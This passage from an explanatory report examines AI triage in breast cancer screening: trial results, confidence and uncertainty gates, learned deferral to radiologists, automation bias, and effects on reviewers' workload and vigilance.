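The AITIC strategy missed 24 cancers that ordinary double reading found. The AI had cleared 11 of them without human review. It had referred the other 13 to two radiologists, who read the exams with AI support and did not recall the women, so a better referral threshold would not have prevented those 13 misses.

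None of these trials measured deaths from breast cancer, so they do not show whether finding more cancers saves lives. In PRAIM, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, so some of the extra diagnoses may lead to unnecessary treatment.

How much reading an AI can safely remove depends on the cutoff score. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several cutoffs on 122,969 Norwegian exams. Leaving exams that scored 1 to 5 unread halved the reading and lowered screen-detected cancers only from 0.61% to 0.60% of exams. Reading only the exams that scored 10 lowered the figure to 0.53%, a loss of about one cancer in eight. For tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026)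 reports a retrospective Norwegian estimate that AI could reduce reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), England launched a trial in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its results should add to the evidence.

### A cancer score is not a confidence score

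These systems route exams mostly by how likely cancer is rather than by how likely the AI is to be right. For exams the AI calls normal, the two rankings are the same, since the lowest cancer scores are also the most confident "normal" answers. Decision referral extends this to both ends of the scale, much like the distance from a threshold described in the section on confidence signals.

But unlike a VLM, the mammography systems answer only one question, and they learned to do so from very large collections of mammograms. PRAIM's AI was trained and validated on more than two million images. A VLM may answer hundreds of different questions or write a whole report, and a probe on its hidden states has to predict errors across all of these outputs. The trials provide no evidence that such a probe ranks errors well.

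They do show that a hospital can run this kind of routing in daily practice, and roughly how radiologists respond to it. AITIC also shows, as the PadChest results did, that a low error rate means little when a disease is rare. The trial left 19,917 exams unread, and 11 of them contained a known cancer, an error rate of 0.06%. If the trial had cleared the same number at random, about 160 would have contained one, an error rate of still only 0.8%. Both gates would meet a 1% limit on selective risk, but the AI left 4% of all known cancers unread, while the random gate would have left 64%.

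### Adding an uncertainty estimate to mammography AI

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study, led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center, that tested something closer to a confidence gate. The AI estimates the probability of malignancy and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. If that uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

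The team used 41,469 past exams from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI was certain about 38% of exams. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the others. The hybrid strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, almost the same as the 6.7 from double reading, and recalled about as many women.

In two of the published examples, the AI's malignancy score was too low for a recall, but its uncertainty estimate was high, so radiologists would have read the exam and found the cancer. In a third, the AI gave a low malignancy score with low uncertainty to a woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, so nobody would have looked at her images.

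The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region, so it comes from the cancer score and doesn't predict correctness independently. The study was also retrospective, so no radiologist worked with the system. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, who would benefit less from any time saved. Under this strategy, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom acknowledges that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests having radiologists check the AI's recalls as well.

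In a study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting, people used the uncertainty information. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that sorts the AI's predictions into three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative, and an uncertain zone where radiologists should rely on their own judgment.

| How radiologists read | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
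|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and the three zones | 93% or 95% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the sensitivity as 93%, but the article gives 95%. Either would be a large improvement, though the negative predictive values show that the mix of cases was very different from routine screening. An unaided value of 66.4% means that a third of the exams radiologists called negative were cancers. If their specificity was between 70% and 90%, about half of all the cases must have had cancer. At a more typical rate of 6 per 1,000, the same readers would have a negative predictive value of over 99% without AI.

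Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC did not differ significantly. The zones may have helped radiologists tell cancers from normal exams, or they may partly have made radiologists more willing to call an exam positive. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, wants larger reader studies and tests in other screening populations.

Hospitals also have to decide who makes the final decision on uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared five arrangements, including one in which the AI decides uncertain cases and one that combines its decision with the radiologist's. The combined arrangement reached an AUROC of 0.884, up from 0.830 for unaided reading. That study was retrospective too, and unaided sensitivity was only 54.8%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

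### Systems that learn when to defer

A confidence gate estimates only whether the AI is likely to be wrong. It would be better to refer cases where a clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. A radiologist's time would be very well used on an obvious error that the AI makes with fair confidence, and poorly used on a case that both would probably get wrong.

A system can learn this from cases that have a true answer, the AI's answer and a clinician's independent reading. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the system refers case $i$ and 0 if it keeps it. Training looks for the referral rule that minimises:

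$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(1-d_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{AI wrong on } i] + d_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{clinician wrong on } i] + \lambda\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the expected reduction in errors needed to justify one reading by a clinician. The ideal rule is to refer a case if the AI's chance of error exceeds the clinician's by more than $\lambda$. In practice, developers replace the yes/no terms with smooth functions so that they can train a network.

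In the 1,000-output example, the AI is wrong on 30% of the referred outputs, and review lowers that to about 10%. Review would lower the error rate among the accepted outputs only from 5% to 3.4%. Reviewers remove one error for every 5 referred outputs they read, but would have to read about 60 accepted outputs to remove one. With $\lambda$ set at 0.05, the learned rule would therefore make the same referrals as the gate. The two rules make different decisions when some of the AI's uncertain cases are equally hard for people.

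Leibig and colleagues did a simple version of this, using radiologists' recorded decisions to choose the two fixed cutoffs on a cancer score that gave the best combined result. *TRUST* (2026) builds the criterion for dismissing a mammogram into the model's training, whereas most earlier work chose a threshold after training. This makes the model better suited to dismissing cases, which is a narrower goal than learning which cases a particular clinician would read correctly.

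Learned deferral needs more data than a gate does, because every training case needs a clinician's reading as well as a true answer. Those readings also go out of date. A rule fitted to three experienced radiologists may refer the wrong cases to their replacements. Clinicians whose readings came from an ordinary mix of patients may also read differently once most of the easy cases are no longer sent to them.

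### What the reviewer should see

Showing a reviewer the AI's answer risks automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. Sánchez's review found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI had missed a cancer. Even physicians trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single or limited studies, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a working department.

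People also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A reviewer who distrusts everything the gate refers could similarly overrule correct outputs, which make up 140 of the 200 referred in the example.

Showing a confidence figure doesn't necessarily help people tell these situations apart. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) draws on a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when told how the system had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, but not when told its overall accuracy. They didn't report understanding the system any better, so a hospital shouldn't choose a display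 by asking clinicians which one they find clearest. It should also test the choice on its own staff, because radiologists at work may respond differently from people in an experiment.

A hospital could build such a display from the labelled cases it used to set the threshold. The software would find the $k$ cases most similar to the new one, for example by comparing hidden states, and show how many of them the AI got right:

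$$\hat{r}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of similar cases, and $y_i$ is 1 if the AI was right on case $i$. If it was right on 15 of 20, the display should show "15 of 20" and not just "75%", because the 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%. The method also depends on how well similarity is measured. If hidden states cluster by scanner, the "similar" cases may have little in common except the scanner used.

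The screening studies differ in how much of the AI's output readers saw, and when. Radiologists in MASAI and AITIC read with AI support, and both trials found more cancers, so showing the AI's output is compatible with good results. In PRAIM, radiologists gave their own reading before an alert could appear, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits automation bias. In a UK study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, none of the ordinary readers saw the AI's opinion. If they decided against a recall and the AI disagreed, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study.

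For a short answer such as a yes/no finding, it is probably safest for the reviewer to read the image and record an answer before seeing the AI's, which is the order PRAIM used for its alerts. If the two answers differ, the reviewer or a colleague checks the image again. The hospital can also compare the reviewer's first and final answers to see how often reviewers changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's. With only the final answers, it could not tell whether a reviewer had deferred to the AI or had already agreed with it.

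Hiding the answer works less well for written reports, because a radiologist who has to write the whole report before seeing the draft saves no time. The radiologist could instead record a few important findings, such as pneumothorax, before opening the draft.

Even a reviewer who sees neither the answer nor the score knows that the gate referred the case, which in the example means a 30% chance that the output is wrong. Mixing some accepted outputs into the same reading list would hide which cases were referred. The hospital already needs specialists to audit a random sample of accepted outputs, so it could use those.

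### Unflagged cases and the reviewer's time

When a clinician reads every case and the gate only calls in a second reader, the danger is that the clinician reads unflagged cases less carefully because of their high scores. Suppose the clinician would normally correct 70% of the 40 high-scoring errors, leaving 12. If that share falls to 40%, 24 remain, and the second readers would have to catch 12 more errors among the flagged cases to make up for it.

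In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with no tag. Some of that difference is appropriate because most normal exams are easy. The study also had no reading times without AI for comparison.

The cancer counts are more informative. In the group that read with AI, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams that the AI had tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where neither radiologist used AI for the final report, they found 25 among 107,164 such exams, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate with AI could mean that radiologists were less vigilant, but they sent a similar share of these exams to a consensus conference (5.2% against 5.1%) and recalled slightly more of the women, which doesn't fit with careless reading. With so few cancers and no randomisation, the gap may be due to chance or to differences in which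 exams radiologists chose to read with AI. Data on interval cancers should help show which explanation is right.

Longer use of AI could also erode doctors' skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. If the effect is real, it matters for a gate because the gate refers the cases where the AI's help is least reliable.

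When AI takes over some of the readings, the share of reading time saved is usually smaller than the share of readings removed, because the cases left for people take longer to read. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that leaving PRAIM's normal-tagged exams unread would remove 56.7% of the readings. But those exams took an average of 39 seconds to read and the others took 67, so reading time would fall by only about 43%. Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap when they simulated replacing the second of two readers with Google's AI in UK screening: reading time fell by 32%, even though the AI took over one of the two initial readings.

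Reviewers also see a higher proportion of difficult cases. In AITIC, about 2.1% of the referred exams contained a known cancer, compared with 0.8% of all exams. Radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose exams they read, compared with 4.8% under ordinary double reading. A department that fills the saved time with more referred cases would have its radiologists making difficult decisions all day, and the 70% correction rate in the example might fall. Hospitals should measure that rate under the workload they plan to run.
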